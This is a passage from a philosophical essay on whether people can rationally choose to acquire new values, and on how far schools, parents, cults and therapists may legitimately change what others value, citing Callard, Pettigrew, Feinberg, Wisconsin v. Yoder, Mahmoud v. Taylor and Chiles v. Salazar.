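In the opera example, someone who locked a man in an opera house for 100 hours would leave him 295 units better off. An economist could subtract something for the fear and lost time, but enough years of happy opera-going would outweigh them. Concluding that the captor wronged him requires a further premise about what people may do to one another to improve their tastes. Von Weizsäcker's approach gives the captor less support, because the prisoner would have preferred to go home. But it does not rule out a patient cult that makes each small step attractive at the time it is taken.

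## Choosing to acquire a value one does not yet have

The opera listener could work out whether to start only because her enjoyment stayed on one scale. Some philosophers doubt that people can choose rationally when the choice will change their values as well. Their reasoning comes down to a short argument:

1. A choice is rational only if it serves the values a person has when she makes it.
2. A really new value isn't one of those values and doesn't follow from them.
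3. So acquiring it for its own sake doesn't serve the values she has.
4. So choosing to acquire it can't be rational.

If the argument is sound, either Daniel acquired nothing new or he had no good reason to spend weeks listening to jazz. Stigler and Becker would say he acquired nothing new. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, doubts that their view covers a man who would rather not be a parent but would put his child first if he had one. It is hard to name a desire that would explain both preferences and be equally strong before and after he had a child.

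### Big decisions and transformative experiences

Edna Ullmann-Margalit (2006), in *Big Decisions*, compared decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for the very small or the very large. Someone picking one of six identical tins off a shelf has no reason to prefer any of them. Marrying, emigrating or having a child will change what a person wants, so her earlier and later selves would weigh the reasons for and against it differently. Ullmann-Margalit thought that any advice would arbitrarily favour one of the two selves. She didn't call such decisions irrational, because that would imply that there was a rational way to make them.

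A man reportedly hesitated to have children because he didn't want to become as boring as his friends had. He eventually had a child, became just as boring and was happy. He disliked the preferences he expected to acquire but approved of them once he had them, so he would give opposite answers before and after if asked which preferences he would rather have.

Some people already want to acquire a value they lack. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything but would like to value frivolity a little more, as his friend Gail does. He expects that he will if he spends more time with her. Giang's present preferences give him a reason to change, but many people who acquire a new value did not want to beforehand.

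The philosopher L. A. Paul added a problem about knowledge in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Friedman (2015) quotes her definitions in *Epistemically Transformative Experience*. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something she could not have learned without having it, and personally transformative if it substantially changes her core preferences or how she experiences being herself. Tasting an unfamiliar fruit might be only epistemically transformative, while becoming a parent is often both. Paul argues in her *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* that descriptions can't replace the experience, because only having it enables a person to imagine accurately what such a life is like. A childless woman therefore can't assign a utility to being a parent, and even if she could, her present preferences might not be the right ones to use.

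Paul proposes that people facing such choices should decide on the basis of "revelation", the discovery of what the experience is like. A woman who wants to find out what being a parent is like, and who she would become, can rationally have a child for that reason. *Choosing to be changed* objects that this ignores moral reasons and the person's sense of who she is. Callard adds that wanting new preferences is as good a reason to emigrate as to have a child. It would be an equally good reason to join a cult, since Elsa also discovered what a new experience was like when she joined one. Daniel, by contrast, wanted to hear what his friend heard in jazz, and no other new experience would have given him that.

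Daniel's decision was also easier than a prospective parent's, because he could stop after any concert and he learned a little more from each one about what loving jazz might be like.

### Weighing present and future selves

Pettigrew thinks that a person facing a choice that may change her values, such as whether to adopt a child, should act on behalf of all her past, present and future selves, much as a government has to act for citizens who want different things. Each self rates a whole life by its own values, and the person takes a weighted average of the ratings.

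In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) works through two cases, leaving out past selves for simplicity. In both, the present self gets a weight of ¾ and the future self ¼.

| Case and choice | Rating now | Later rating, having chosen it | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant man: adopt | 8 | 128 | 38 |
| Reluctant man: stay child-free | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Eager man: adopt | 128 | 12 | 99 |
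| Eager man: stay child-free | 120 | 120 | 120 |

Under this method, the reluctant man should adopt, because he would gain so much by his later values. A future weight of just over 1/30 would be enough, since 8 + 120 × (1/30) = 12. The eager man should not adopt, even though he would want the child beforehand and be glad of it afterwards. As a parent he would rate his life at only 12, although he would rate the child-free alternative lower still, at 8.

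The result of Pettigrew's method depends heavily on how much weight each self gets. Pettigrew holds that people must normally give every self some weight, and more to a past self whose sacrifices benefit them now. They may give less to a future self in whom they don't recognise themselves, and none to one whose values they find morally abhorrent. The method also assumes that different selves' ratings are comparable, and Pettigrew devotes a chapter to whether they are.

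A cult could exploit Pettigrew's weighting of present and future values. Suppose a recruit rates life in the cult at −100 and life outside it at 20, but the cult would make him rate membership at 1,000. With Pettigrew's weights of ¾ for his present values and ¼ for his future ones, joining scores ¾ × (−100) + ¼ × 1,000 = 175, so he should join. He can disregard the self he would become if the cult is devoted to cruelty, but not merely because that self would love jazz. Pettigrew allows but doesn't require him to give that self less weight because he doesn't recognise himself in it. If he cut the weight to a tenth, joining would score only 10, and he should stay out.

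### Callard's aspirant

Callard thinks these philosophers have overlooked aspiration, which means working to acquire a value that one so far grasps only dimly. They assume that a person either makes a change because of values she already has or simply undergoes it. Learning to enjoy meat for the sake of hospitality was a change of the first kind, which Callard calls self-cultivation.

Her own example is classics, which she went to Berkeley to study in her early twenties. Asked what she hoped to gain, she would have said something vague about a fulfilling life. She struggled through thousands of pages of translation, wrote Greek prose in the style of Herodotus, and learned Italian so that she could go to Rome to speak Latin. She had set herself the task of coming to like the subject, rather than sampling it as people sample ice cream. In time she felt grateful to the scribes who copied the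 manuscripts, and then responsible for keeping the texts alive for others. She began to see the value of the work through those feelings, though she later left for philosophy.

Callard still has to explain what reason the person had at the beginning. In *Proleptic Reasons* (2016) and her book *Aspiration*, she calls it a "proleptic" reason, meaning one that anticipates a value the person can't yet fully appreciate. In *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration* (2019), Katsafanas retells Callard's main example with two students in a music class who both want a good grade. Brad doesn't mind whether he comes to understand music, but Jane would refuse any way of getting the grade that didn't also help her appreciate music. She often has to make herself listen, sometimes by promising herself chocolate.

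If Jane said she listens because music is valuable in itself, she would be claiming a love of music she doesn't have. If she said she listens for the grade, she would be describing Brad. Callard thinks listing both reasons doesn't help, because someone who fully had both would be a music lover who had strangely enrolled in a music appreciation class. So Jane has one reason with two sides. The grade and the chocolate appeal to the person she is now, but her reason also reflects the person she is trying to become. On this account, the argument goes wrong at the start, because people can act rationally on a value they don't yet fully have.

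Someone might reply that Jane must already have some general aim that music serves, such as being well-rounded. In a similar example from the philosopher David Schmidtz, Kate wants to do something with her life and goes to medical school. Callard asks how Kate got from the general aim to medicine. If she picked at random, the move to medicine wasn't something she did, and if medicine satisfied a desire she already had, she wants it only as a means to satisfy that desire. Callard thinks Kate gradually came to see what was good about medicine.

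### The student as child, consumer and aspirant

Callard's best evidence that aspiration exists is university education, which she thinks other accounts distort. On the parental model, teachers understand the value of what they teach, but the pupil doesn't have to. She works because she trusts her teachers, has to attend, enjoys some of the tasks or gets rewards. Callard thinks this model suits young children but is disrespectful to adults, because adults should be in charge of how they change.

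Students go to university partly to find out what is worth wanting, and a teacher who gave them only what they already wanted would leave out most of what she has to offer. On the consumer model, by contrast, the student already knows what she wants and pays for it, just as a good shopper who goes out for milk doesn't come home with magazines. Callard admits that this oversimplifies shopping, since people sometimes buy things hoping to become someone different.

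On the aspirational model, the student does the learning herself but can't do it alone. Callard's best teacher would listen intently, then say, "Another sentence." Callard would panic, then find she had more to say. The teacher neither supplied the thought nor treated Callard as a customer who already knew what she wanted.

New students often can't name the value they are looking for. Callard started in physics and came to classics through it. She argues that ordinary curiosity doesn't explain this, because people are curious only about what they already think there is to know, and learning to ask a physicist's questions is part of learning physics. That seems too strict, since a student may start out curious about why the sky is blue and become curious about things she had never heard of, without ever needing a new kind of reason.

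### Are proleptic reasons needed?

Katsafanas agrees that people set out to acquire new values but thinks ordinary reasons can explain how they do so. He used to detest running, though he liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and facing a challenge. With practice, running became easier, and he noticed pleasures he had missed, such as control over his fatigue. Eventually he loved running itself. He had enough reason to run at every stage, and only the mix of reasons changed.

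Callard could reply that the runner was cultivating himself rather than aspiring, since running served things he already liked. If so, self-cultivation can also lead to a new value, and the distinction between self-cultivation and aspiration is less sharp than she needs.

Jane's reason isn't a simple sum, but Katsafanas also denies that this makes it unusual. An athlete may want both to win and to face opponents who could beat him. Together these desires make him look for difficult but beatable opponents, and nobody thinks this calls for a special theory. Nor is it unusual to have only a rough idea of one's goal. Jane can say that music seems valuable, that people she respects love it, and that she is trying to find out why.

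Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, makes the more damaging complaint that Callard's music student hardly seems to want music. The student believes music is valuable, reproaches herself for not enjoying it and bribes herself to sit through it. Wolfson suspects that she mainly wants to think better of herself. A more recognisable student has heard something that baffled, repelled and intrigued her at once, as free improvisation did Wolfson, and takes the class to hear more in it. When her enthusiasm fades, she can remind herself of what drew her in. Her partial grasp of music's value already gives her a reason to take the class, so she doesn't need to rely on a reason that only her future self will have.

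Wolfson and Katsafanas are more convincing than Callard on this point, and Daniel fits their descriptions. He trusted his friend's taste and was curious about what he was missing, which gave him enough reason to go to a few concerts. The argument that he couldn't rationally acquire the value therefore fails at its second step, which assumes that a person either has a value fully or lacks it entirely. But Callard's contrast between Jane and Brad still holds, since Jane would refuse a pill that produced good essays without any appreciation of music, whereas Brad would take it.

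### Could a recruit to a cult aspire?

Callard assumes that the changes she discusses are for the better, and she holds that the distinction between aspiration and self-cultivation makes sense only for such changes. According to Wolfson, she denies in *Aspiration* that anyone trying to become a mobster can be an aspirant, because there is no value there to discover. Wolfson objects that the Mafia's code of silence is a value in the sense her account requires, since people care about it and build their lives around it.

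A cult recruit's experience may be no different from a music student's. Suppose that Elsa, before anyone drugs her, watches the cult's members listening to jazz and senses that they have found something in it that she can't yet hear. She is ashamed of her indifference, goes to every session, promises herself chocolate if she pays attention, and refuses to fake devotion. If Jane has a proleptic reason, then Elsa has one too.

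Callard's answer about the mobster doesn't exclude Elsa, because jazz is worth loving. It might exclude a recruit who is learning to worship a worthless leader, but only by judging what he will come to value. The recruit can't use this answer when deciding whether to join, because he doesn't yet know whether the leader has any admirable qualities.

Callard's more useful requirement, which comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, is that a person change in response to what she takes to be reasons. Once the drugs and coercion take over, Elsa is no longer responding to anything she hears in the music, so she has stopped aspiring, even if she had begun to. But a gentler cult could show her invented testimony that jazz had transformed its members' lives. She would still be responding to what she took to be reasons, so ruling out this cult also requires a condition about truth.

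How the group treats her also matters. Callard describes aspirants as needy and vulnerable because they rely on mentors to tell them whether they are getting it right. Professors give guidance on the condition that the student devotes herself to their subject, but they don't act as substitute parents. A cult offers one direction and makes leaving difficult, whereas a student who drops physics for classics or the theatre is still getting an education. A graduate programme in classics has a narrower aim, but Callard was able to leave hers.

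One feature of Callard's picture of the aspirant would help a cult leader. Jane sees her lack of enjoyment as a defect in herself. A leader would be glad if his recruits did the same, because those who felt nothing would blame themselves and try harder. Wolfson's student, by contrast, may decide after a fair try that music isn't for her, and Daniel could have told his friend the same about jazz. If Elsa must always treat her boredom as her own failing, she can't find out that there was nothing worth hearing.

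## Educating children who cannot yet consent

Callard's students chose to enroll, and Callard herself could leave classics for philosophy, but a five-year-old doesn't choose her school, her first language or her family's religion. She also can't meaningfully consent to how these will change her, because she has no settled idea of who she wants to be. *Special Agents*, an essay on parental authority, likens parents to professionals whose clients borrow their expertise, except that a child has to borrow far more. Leaving her alone wouldn't solve the problem, because children need some habits before they can weigh reasons. Philosophers have therefore asked what adults owe the person she will become.

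### Rights held in trust

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg gave the best-known answer in *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980). Adults and children share some rights, such as the right not to be beaten. Children also have a right to food and care because they depend on others for them. Only adults can exercise rights such as choosing a religion, a spouse or a job, but Feinberg argued that children hold these too, as "rights-in-trust". Parents, schools and governments must save them for the child, as a trustee looks after money for an heir. *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001), an article in Philosophy of Education, adds that the trustee protects these rights partly from the child herself.

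Cutting off a two-month-old's legs would violate, in advance, her right to walk down the street, even though she can't walk yet. Similarly, parents who never let a daughter learn to read would leave her with little ability to use her right, as an adult, to choose her work. Feinberg still expected parents to pass on their own values by example and instruction.

He applied the idea to *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, a 1972 US Supreme Court case. The Amish are a Christian people who mostly farm, live apart from modern society and consider eight years of school enough. Wisconsin required all children to attend school until they were 16. Jonas Yoder and two other Amish fathers kept their children, aged 14 and 15, at home after the eighth grade, and a local court fined each father $5. Teaching American History's *Wisconsin v. Yoder* explains that the Supreme Court ordered a religious exemption from the law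 for Amish teenagers. The justices accepted that high school would press these teenagers to adopt worldly values at the age when they would normally be joining the adult community. They also thought another year or two of classes would add little for someone who was going to be an Amish farmer and was already learning how.

Feinberg objected that this assumed the children would stay. He thought an impartial decision would aim to equip a child for whatever life turned out to suit her. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Wisconsin v. Yoder* reports that Justice William Douglas, who dissented in part, was also concerned about the children's own interests and pointed out that an Amish child might want to be a pianist or an astronaut. Yet Feinberg thought the legal case was close, because the two disputed years made little difference to the careers open to these children. Someone who leaves school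 at 16 can't become an astronaut either. He still believed that an able pupil whose parents ended her education at 14 or 16 had lost something they should have been keeping for her.

### How open a future must be

In some passages, Feinberg wanted children to reach adulthood with as many open options as possible. In others, he asked only that adults not close "certain key options". The first demand is hard to defend in ordinary cases involving talent and language.

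Suppose a girl of five has an exceptional gift for the violin. If she practises four hours a day until she is 18, she will have spent about 19,000 hours on it and may have a concert career. She will almost certainly have lost the chance to be a champion gymnast, because gymnasts also have to start young. If her parents limit her practice, they close off the concert career instead. Counting the options doesn't help them decide, since nobody can say whether being a violinist is one option or hundreds, one for each orchestra she might join.

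Parents who speak only Hungarian to a baby make it unlikely that she will ever speak Japanese like a native. But if they waited until she could choose a language, she would have no language and hardly any other options. They have to limit some of her options before she can object in order to give her a future worth having.

Joseph Millum, in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* (2014), argues that Feinberg's method nevertheless commits him to the maximal demand. If children's rights come from adults' rights, and adults may choose any religion or career, nothing in the method makes some choices more important than others. Millum imagines Graeme, whose local church admits only people baptised as infants. The church leader offers to baptise Graeme's baby daughter at home for free, but Graeme refuses, closing an option she would have had as an adult. In another of his examples,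 Shamina takes a good job in another city, where her musical son's new school has no music lessons and teaches one fewer language. It is hard to believe that either parent has violated a child's rights.

Millum also denies that the right follows from respect for autonomy, which he takes to mean respecting what people decide now. If Amitabh lends Bailu his pen today, she may take it, even though he refused yesterday and would refuse tomorrow. A small child has made no autonomous decision to respect. That doesn't settle the matter, because a trustee who spends a six-year-old heir's money can't excuse himself by saying that she hadn't yet decided how to use it. But the heir has a claim to that money, and whether a child has a similar claim to violin lessons is the question in dispute. Millum is therefore right that Feinberg needs an independent account of which options children are owed.

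Most philosophers who now appeal to a child's right to an open future mean that children should have a fair range of options. Mianna Lotz (2006), in *Feinberg, Mills, and the Child's Right to an Open Future*, holds that parents should help to provide feasible and valuable options, along with the skills to find information, reflect and deliberate independently. The young violinist may then practise for hours, as long as she also gets a decent general education and would still have other good options if she gave up the violin. Millum finds this sensible. His only objection is that we need other arguments to decide which options are valuable, and once we have them, the phrase "open future" adds nothing.

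In *The Child's Right to an Open Future?* (2003), the American philosopher Claudia Mills attacked the ideal of an open future, arguing that openness is one substantive ideal of how to live and competes with others. Parents who give a child a term of ballet, a term of chess and a tour of the world's religions are teaching her to sample things and keep her distance from them. The child may never know what it is like to grow up wholly inside a tradition, and she can't choose that at 18.

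The best reply treats openness as protection against parents' mistakes, not as a goal for the child's whole life. Parents can bring up a daughter firmly in their faith, without introducing her to the alternatives, and still make sure that she could earn a living and find friends outside it. Without that preparation, she would have no choice but to stay. This view still assumes that her adult judgement matters more than the security of never having to use it, which some Amish parents would reject. But it requires much less of them than an upbringing devoted to trying out different ways of life.

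Even a wide range of options may mean little if a child learns to want only one of them. A father might pay for lessons in everything while making it plain that he would be proud of his daughter only if she became a doctor. Millum thinks that shaping her preferences doesn't in itself violate any right derived from adults' rights, because adults have no right that others leave their preferences alone. The method can still be wrong. Hypnotising a man without his consent so that he stops wanting whisky wrongs him, while telling him about the evidence linking alcohol with cancer doesn't. Similarly, Millum holds that parents who brainwash a child wrong her by damaging her ability to think for herself. Whether the father has done this depends on whether his daughter can still ask herself if she wants to be a doctor.

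### Enabling children to choose, and encouraging them to

Few philosophers deny that children should become able to ask such questions, but they disagree about how far schools should encourage children to ask them. In *Civic Education and Liberal Legitimacy* (1998), the philosopher of education Harry Brighouse distinguishes two aims. Autonomy-facilitating education gives pupils the skills to examine their own values, while autonomy-promoting education also tries to get them to use those skills. Brighouse defends only the facilitating kind. He compares it to Latin lessons, which enable pupils to use Latin without trying to ensure that they will.

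Under this plan, a girl from a strict religious home would learn what Buddhists and atheists believe, how religious thinkers answer objections, and how to spot a bad argument. The school wouldn't have failed if she never applied these skills to her own faith.

Eamonn Callan asks for more in *Creating Citizens* (1997). He argues that citizens of a free society must accept that reasonable people will disagree about how to live, and that nobody can sincerely accept this while refusing ever to think about her own beliefs. He wants schools, at some stage, to have pupils engage sympathetically with ways of life that conflict with their parents'. He also holds that parents have no right to make a child "servile", meaning so ignorantly hostile to every alternative that she can't consider one. Callan has a point against Brighouse, because a girl too frightened of other beliefs to think about them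 can't really examine her own, whatever skills she has practised.

Many religious parents object to both aims. They argue that promoting autonomy makes the state take sides. Some people think a good life consists in obeying God, and a school that praises independent choice teaches their children that this belief is wrong.

Opponents of teaching children the skills of autonomy argue that those skills don't stay unused. A child who spends years comparing religions is likely to start seeing her own as one among several, which changes how she holds it. Brighouse's comparison with Latin is weak here, since most adults rarely need Latin but meet arguments about how to live every day. Young children also cannot make such comparisons. In the evidence for a recent Supreme Court case, one couple feared lessons that contradicted their faith because their son "loves his teachers and implicitly trusts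 them".

The point about trust is a good reason to delay such lessons but a much weaker reason never to give them, because a 15-year-old is better able than a five-year-old to hear a teacher describe a belief without adopting it. By this standard, the Amish parents in *Yoder* had the harder case, since they withdrew their children at about the age when the children could have begun to judge for themselves. Their strongest answer would be that teenagers, though more independent of their teachers, are very susceptible to one another's influence.

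### New textbooks in China

These parents are right that schooling can change what pupils value. In *Curriculum and Ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) studied a reform in which China's government openly tried to do this. The Ministry of Education wanted schools to "form in students a correct worldview". Provinces introduced new high-school politics textbooks in different years between 2004 and 2010, always starting with the entering class. Two pupils a year apart at the same school could therefore spend three years studying entirely different textbooks.

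This allowed the researchers to separate the effect of the books from other changes. Suppose trust in officials rises from 3.0 to 3.3 between two neighbouring year groups in a province that switched books between them, and from 3.1 to 3.2 between the same year groups in a province that didn't switch. The estimated effect of the books is then 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. The method assumes that the two provinces would otherwise have changed alike. In support of this, the researchers found almost no sign that attitudes were moving in the government's direction before the new books arrived.

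They surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University in 2013, one to four years after the students had left school. Those who had used the new books trusted government officials more, thought bribery less common and less effective, and considered China more democratic. They were also more sceptical of free markets and of democracy without constraints. The books shifted these attitudes by roughly 0.1 to 0.2 of a standard deviation, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to between the 54th and the 58th. Trust in banks, foreign investors and people in general didn't change, so the books hadn't simply made students more trusting.

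The researchers also calculated persuasion rates, the share of people who adopted a view because of the books, out of those who would not otherwise have held it. The median across all questions was 8 per cent. If half of a class of 100 would have held a view anyway, a rate of 8 per cent means that the books won over four of the other 50. Across a whole country, the same rate would amount to a very large number of people.

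The government didn't get everything it wanted. Students' sense of national identity hardly changed, and their support for protecting the environment either fell slightly or did not change. Only 18.6 per cent of the university's undergraduates completed the survey, which could have biased the results if the books affected who replied. The researchers later questioned 347 students who had ignored the original invitation. Among them, the effects ran in the same direction as in the original survey on eight of twelve measures, including trust in officials and doubts about markets, but the results for political behaviour and for faith in ordinary people's judgement looked quite different.

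Many readers will find the reform sinister and still want their own schools to teach respect for courts and elections. Cantoni and colleagues observe that their results support both the fear that elites will use schools to indoctrinate and the hope that schools can build democratic values. Intent alone can't separate indoctrination from civic education, because every civics teacher also intends to shape pupils.

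Accuracy is part of the difference. Some of the new material was informative. The word "election" appeared twice in the old books and 120 times in the new ones, and students who used the new books were more likely to know that China elects village heads. But neighbouring year groups lived under the same officials, so a real fall in corruption can't explain why one group thought bribery less common than the other. The study doesn't show which group was closer to the truth.

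The government also stood to gain from the trust its books created, and it gave pupils little opportunity to dispute them. Almost every province used the same politics textbooks, and the university entrance exam tested their contents. The new books taught that political participation without the Communist Party's leadership is disorderly. Officials wanted the reform to increase class discussion and reduce memorising, but students reported no real change in how their teachers taught.

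A civics course differs in kind from the Chinese one if pupils read critics of their constitution and can argue against it without losing marks. A course that tests pupils on the constitution's virtues is closer to the Chinese one, even if its content is better. Much civic education in democracies probably falls between these two kinds of course.

### Mahmoud v. Taylor

American parents and schools are now fighting over the same power. In 2022 the school board of Montgomery County, Maryland, added storybooks with gay and transgender characters to English lessons, including five for children aged about 5 to 11. In one, *Prince & Knight*, a prince marries a knight and the whole kingdom celebrates. At first the Board told parents when teachers would use the books and excused children whose parents objected. It stopped doing both in 2023, arguing that the growing number of requests was disrupting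 classes and that walk-outs would stigmatise some pupils. Muslim, Catholic and Orthodox parents sued for the right to withdraw their own children, but did not ask for the books to be removed.

In June 2025, the U.S. Supreme Court voted six to three in *Mahmoud v. Taylor* to grant the parents a temporary order while their lawsuit continued. Justice Samuel Alito relied heavily on *Yoder* and held that a government burdens parents' religious freedom when it requires them to submit their children to teaching that poses "a very real threat of undermining" the beliefs they want to pass on. The government must then show that its policy is narrowly designed to serve an interest of the highest importance. The Board couldn't do so, partly because it already let parents withdraw children from sex education.

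Alito told courts to consider the children's age and whether a school presents material neutrally or with pressure to conform. He cited the Board's advice to teachers on what to say if a child claimed that someone born a girl can't be a boy: "That comment is hurtful." Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, quoted other parts of the same advice. If a child said her religion forbids being gay, a teacher could answer that not everyone believes this but people can still respect one another. The Board had also promised that nobody would have to change how they felt.

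Both justices described the advice accurately. Telling a six-year-old that others disagree with her family is close to what Brighouse recommends, but telling her that her view is hurtful promotes a value. Many people will agree with that value, but the parents had reason to say that this went beyond exposure. The majority's rule applies to more than this example, because Alito wrote that calling a lesson mere "exposure" doesn't settle whether it is a burden. Sotomayor warned that almost any lesson might conflict with some parent's religion, and that schools short of money would drop books to avoid lawsuits.

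Lawyers still disagree about how much the ruling changes. A contributor to Brookings' *Legal experts weigh in on the implications of the 2025 Supreme Court term* points out that schools may still teach such books, and thinks the Court mainly strengthened an opt-out parents often already had. Asma Uddin (2025), in *When inclusion becomes compulsion*, considers it a nuanced decision about pluralism where the state requires moral instruction for young children. According to the news site Bastion Daily, the Montgomery County board has since made a court-enforceable agreement to pay $1.5 million in damages and restore the opt-outs.

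The Court protected a right of parents, which won't help a pupil who disagrees with her parents. Lotz argues that atheist parents shouldn't stop their child from attending a church meeting if she wants to go. Millum suggests that respect for the child's present wishes explains this just as well as concern for her open future does. If so, a Catholic couple's daughter who wants to stay in class for *Prince & Knight* has some claim to do so.

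It can be hard to tell what a child's own wishes are. After one pupil asked the Montgomery County board to let students opt out of material that went against their religion, a board member wondered aloud whether the pupil had been "parroting dogma" learned from her parents. The pupil may have been, but a classmate who praised the material might equally have been repeating a teacher's views.

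## Therapy, consent and later approval

Adults who see a therapist are often asking someone to change what they want. A man who drinks too much would like to want alcohol less, and a woman with depression may wish she wanted anything at all. Unlike schoolchildren, they can choose their therapist, ask what the treatment involves and stop going. If consent can make it acceptable to change a person's preferences, it should do so in therapy.

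### How therapists change desires

Exposure therapy weakens aversions. A woman who is afraid of dogs might look at photographs of them, then watch a dog across a park, and finally stroke one, each time staying long enough to find that what she dreads doesn't happen. Psychologists used to think that the fear wore off. Many now think that she learns that dogs are usually safe, and that this competes with the old fear without erasing it. This would explain why fears sometimes come back in unfamiliar places. She may have the therapy because of something she already wants, such as to visit a sister who keeps dogs.

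In behavioural activation, a treatment for depression, patients do things before they want to. Depressed people tend to give up activities they no longer look forward to, and so miss the pleasure that might have revived their interest. The therapist helps the patient plan an activity, such as a swim on Tuesday, and the patient goes whatever her mood. In 1996 Neil Jacobson and colleagues randomly assigned 150 depressed patients to activation alone, activation with training in challenging negative thoughts, or full cognitive therapy. The three groups did about equally well. As with Aristotle's learners, the desire follows the action, though these patients are mostly recovering old preferences.

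The psychologist William Miller developed motivational interviewing in the 1980s, later with Stephen Rollnick, for people who only half want to change. The counsellor avoids arguing for sobriety, because a drinker under pressure tends to defend his drinking. She might instead ask how important cutting down is to him, from 0 to 10. If he answers 4, she asks why he didn't say 1, and he starts listing his own reasons to drink less. Her choice of question affects which of his reasons he gives, since asking why he didn't say 8 would have brought out his reasons to carry on. Miller and Rollnick therefore advise counsellors to stay neutral where neither choice is clearly better for the client, such as whether to donate a kidney.

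Acceptance and commitment therapy, which Steven Hayes and colleagues developed, teaches people to live with unwanted feelings rather than try to remove them. A man who avoids his friends because he is anxious learns to treat "they'll laugh at me" as a passing thought, and to go out while still feeling anxious. The therapist also helps him work out what he values, perhaps by asking what he would like people to say at his funeral. He is supposed to choose these values himself, but he does so in front of a therapist whose good opinion he may want, and "a loving father" is easier to say there than "a ruthless businessman".

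### Whose values patients acquire

In 1955 the psychologist David Rosenthal reported a study of 12 patients who had answered questions about sex, aggression and authority before and after therapy. Those who improved tended to move towards their therapists' moral values, while those who didn't improve tended to move away. Later reviews, including one by Larry Beutler and John Bergan in 1991, often found the same link between improvement and what psychologists call value convergence. Alan Tjeltveit (1986) thought "value conversion" a more honest name, because most of the change is in the patients' values.

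The finding is weaker evidence of influence than it looks. Suppose a man in despair rates the importance of friendship at 1 out of 10, while his therapist and most other people rate it at 6. If he recovers and goes back to 6, he has converged on his therapist, even if his therapist never affected his view of friendship. Researchers could check this by seeing whether patients move closer to their own therapist than to other therapists. Reviewers also found the link between convergence and improvement clearest when therapists judged who had improved, and a therapist may think a patient is healthier because he now agrees with her.

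Months of intimate conversation with an authority probably have some effect on a person's values, but a patient who asks for help with insomnia hasn't asked for new opinions about divorce. The psychologist Paul Meehl warned in 1959 that a therapist could become a "crypto-missionary". Allen Bergin argued in 1980 that therapists can't keep their values out of their work and should therefore be open about them. Openness lets patients object or go elsewhere, but it may also show an anxious patient what to say to please the therapist.

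Tjeltveit wanted therapists to influence only values that bear on mental health and that the client has agreed to work on, and to leave religious and political values alone. Some values are both relevant to mental health and religious or political. If a religious woman is miserable because she always puts her husband's wishes first, a therapist who encourages her to assert herself is treating the misery and also taking a position on her faith. The woman could consent to this if the therapist warned her, but therapists may not notice all the values they convey.

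### Efforts to change sexual orientation

Some people ask a counsellor to make them less attracted to their own sex. Practitioners of this treatment, usually called conversion therapy, once gave such clients electric shocks or drugs that caused nausea, but now mostly talk to them. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a 2019 Colorado law that banned licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, but allowed them to support a minor's "identity exploration" or gender transition. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who offers only talk therapy, said she has no predetermined goals and helps clients pursue their own. Some of her clients are content with their orientation, while others want to reduce unwanted attractions.

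The Court ruled 8–1 for Chiles. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the law, as applied to talk therapy, discriminated by viewpoint, because a counsellor could help a client accept being gay but couldn't help the same client try to change. The lower courts must now apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, and SCOTUSblog reports that the justices strongly hinted the ban would fail it. The Court didn't find that the therapy works or is safe. Justice Elena Kagan, who agreed with the result, added that a law restricting what counsellors say without favouring one side would raise a harder question.

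Gorsuch complained that the law, unlike malpractice law in some cases, gave clients no way to consent to treatment that departs from the professional standard. He also pointed out that the American Psychiatric Association listed homosexuality as a mental disorder in 1952. By Colorado's reasoning, a state could have banned counsellors from affirming gay clients at the time. This is a good reason not to let current professional opinion settle what clients may ask for, but it doesn't make any particular client's request well informed.

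Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissenting, cited the American Psychological Association's finding that there was no empirical evidence that therapy in childhood can alter adult same-sex orientation. She also cited reports of depression, self-hatred and suicidal thoughts from people who had been through such therapy. Many of those who felt better at first described bad effects later. Jackson argued that harm was likely because the therapy treats clients' orientation as a defect, and because it sets a goal they can't reach, so they blame themselves for failing.

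In a 2020 study, Caitlin Ryan and colleagues asked 245 gay, bisexual and transgender Americans in their early twenties about their adolescence. Among those who recalled no attempt to change their sexual orientation, 22 per cent had attempted suicide. The figure was 48 per cent among those whose parents had tried to change it, and 63 per cent among those whose parents had also involved therapists or religious leaders. These differences don't prove that the attempts caused the harm, since such parents may also have been harsher in other ways. But there is no comparable evidence that such attempts help.

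A client's consent is worth little if he expects something the counsellor can't deliver. *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance* distinguishes ignorance from false belief, such as the belief that burning sage sterilises an operating theatre. Daniel was ignorant of what it was like to love jazz, and nobody could have told him. A client who thinks his counsellor can make him straight has a false belief, which she could correct by telling him that she can't.

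How he came to want the change also matters. A teenager may want to be straight because his parents and church have taught him to despise what he is. An adult who has examined his faith and wants to live by it is in a different position, but a counsellor can help him do that while telling him that his attractions probably won't change.

Colorado has since rewritten its conversion therapy law. According to Hotspots Magazine's *Colorado Signs New LGBTQ Conversion Therapy Protections After Supreme Court Ruling* (2026), therapists may not impose "a predetermined outcome" on a young person's orientation or gender identity. People harmed by conversion therapy can sue under the state's malpractice law, as Wilson (2026) reports in *Colorado governor signs bill allowing people to sue for damages*. Michigan, however, has agreed not to enforce its ban, according to WMUK's *MI agrees not to enforce conversion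 therapy ban* (2026).

Colorado now regulates how therapists work rather than which change the client seeks. If Chiles's account of her work is accurate, she may already comply. It is harder to establish whether a 15-year-old's stated goal is really his own, and even a therapist who imposes nothing may be working toward a goal that came from his parents.

### Agreeing in advance

A surgeon gets informed consent by explaining an operation and its risks. A man with a bad knee can weigh these because he will judge the repaired knee by the standards he has now. Someone considering a new value often can't weigh the change this way, because it may be transformative in L. A. Paul's sense. If an ambitious woman considers therapy that would make her care less about success, she must judge the result either by her current values, which she would lose, or by ones she doesn't yet have.

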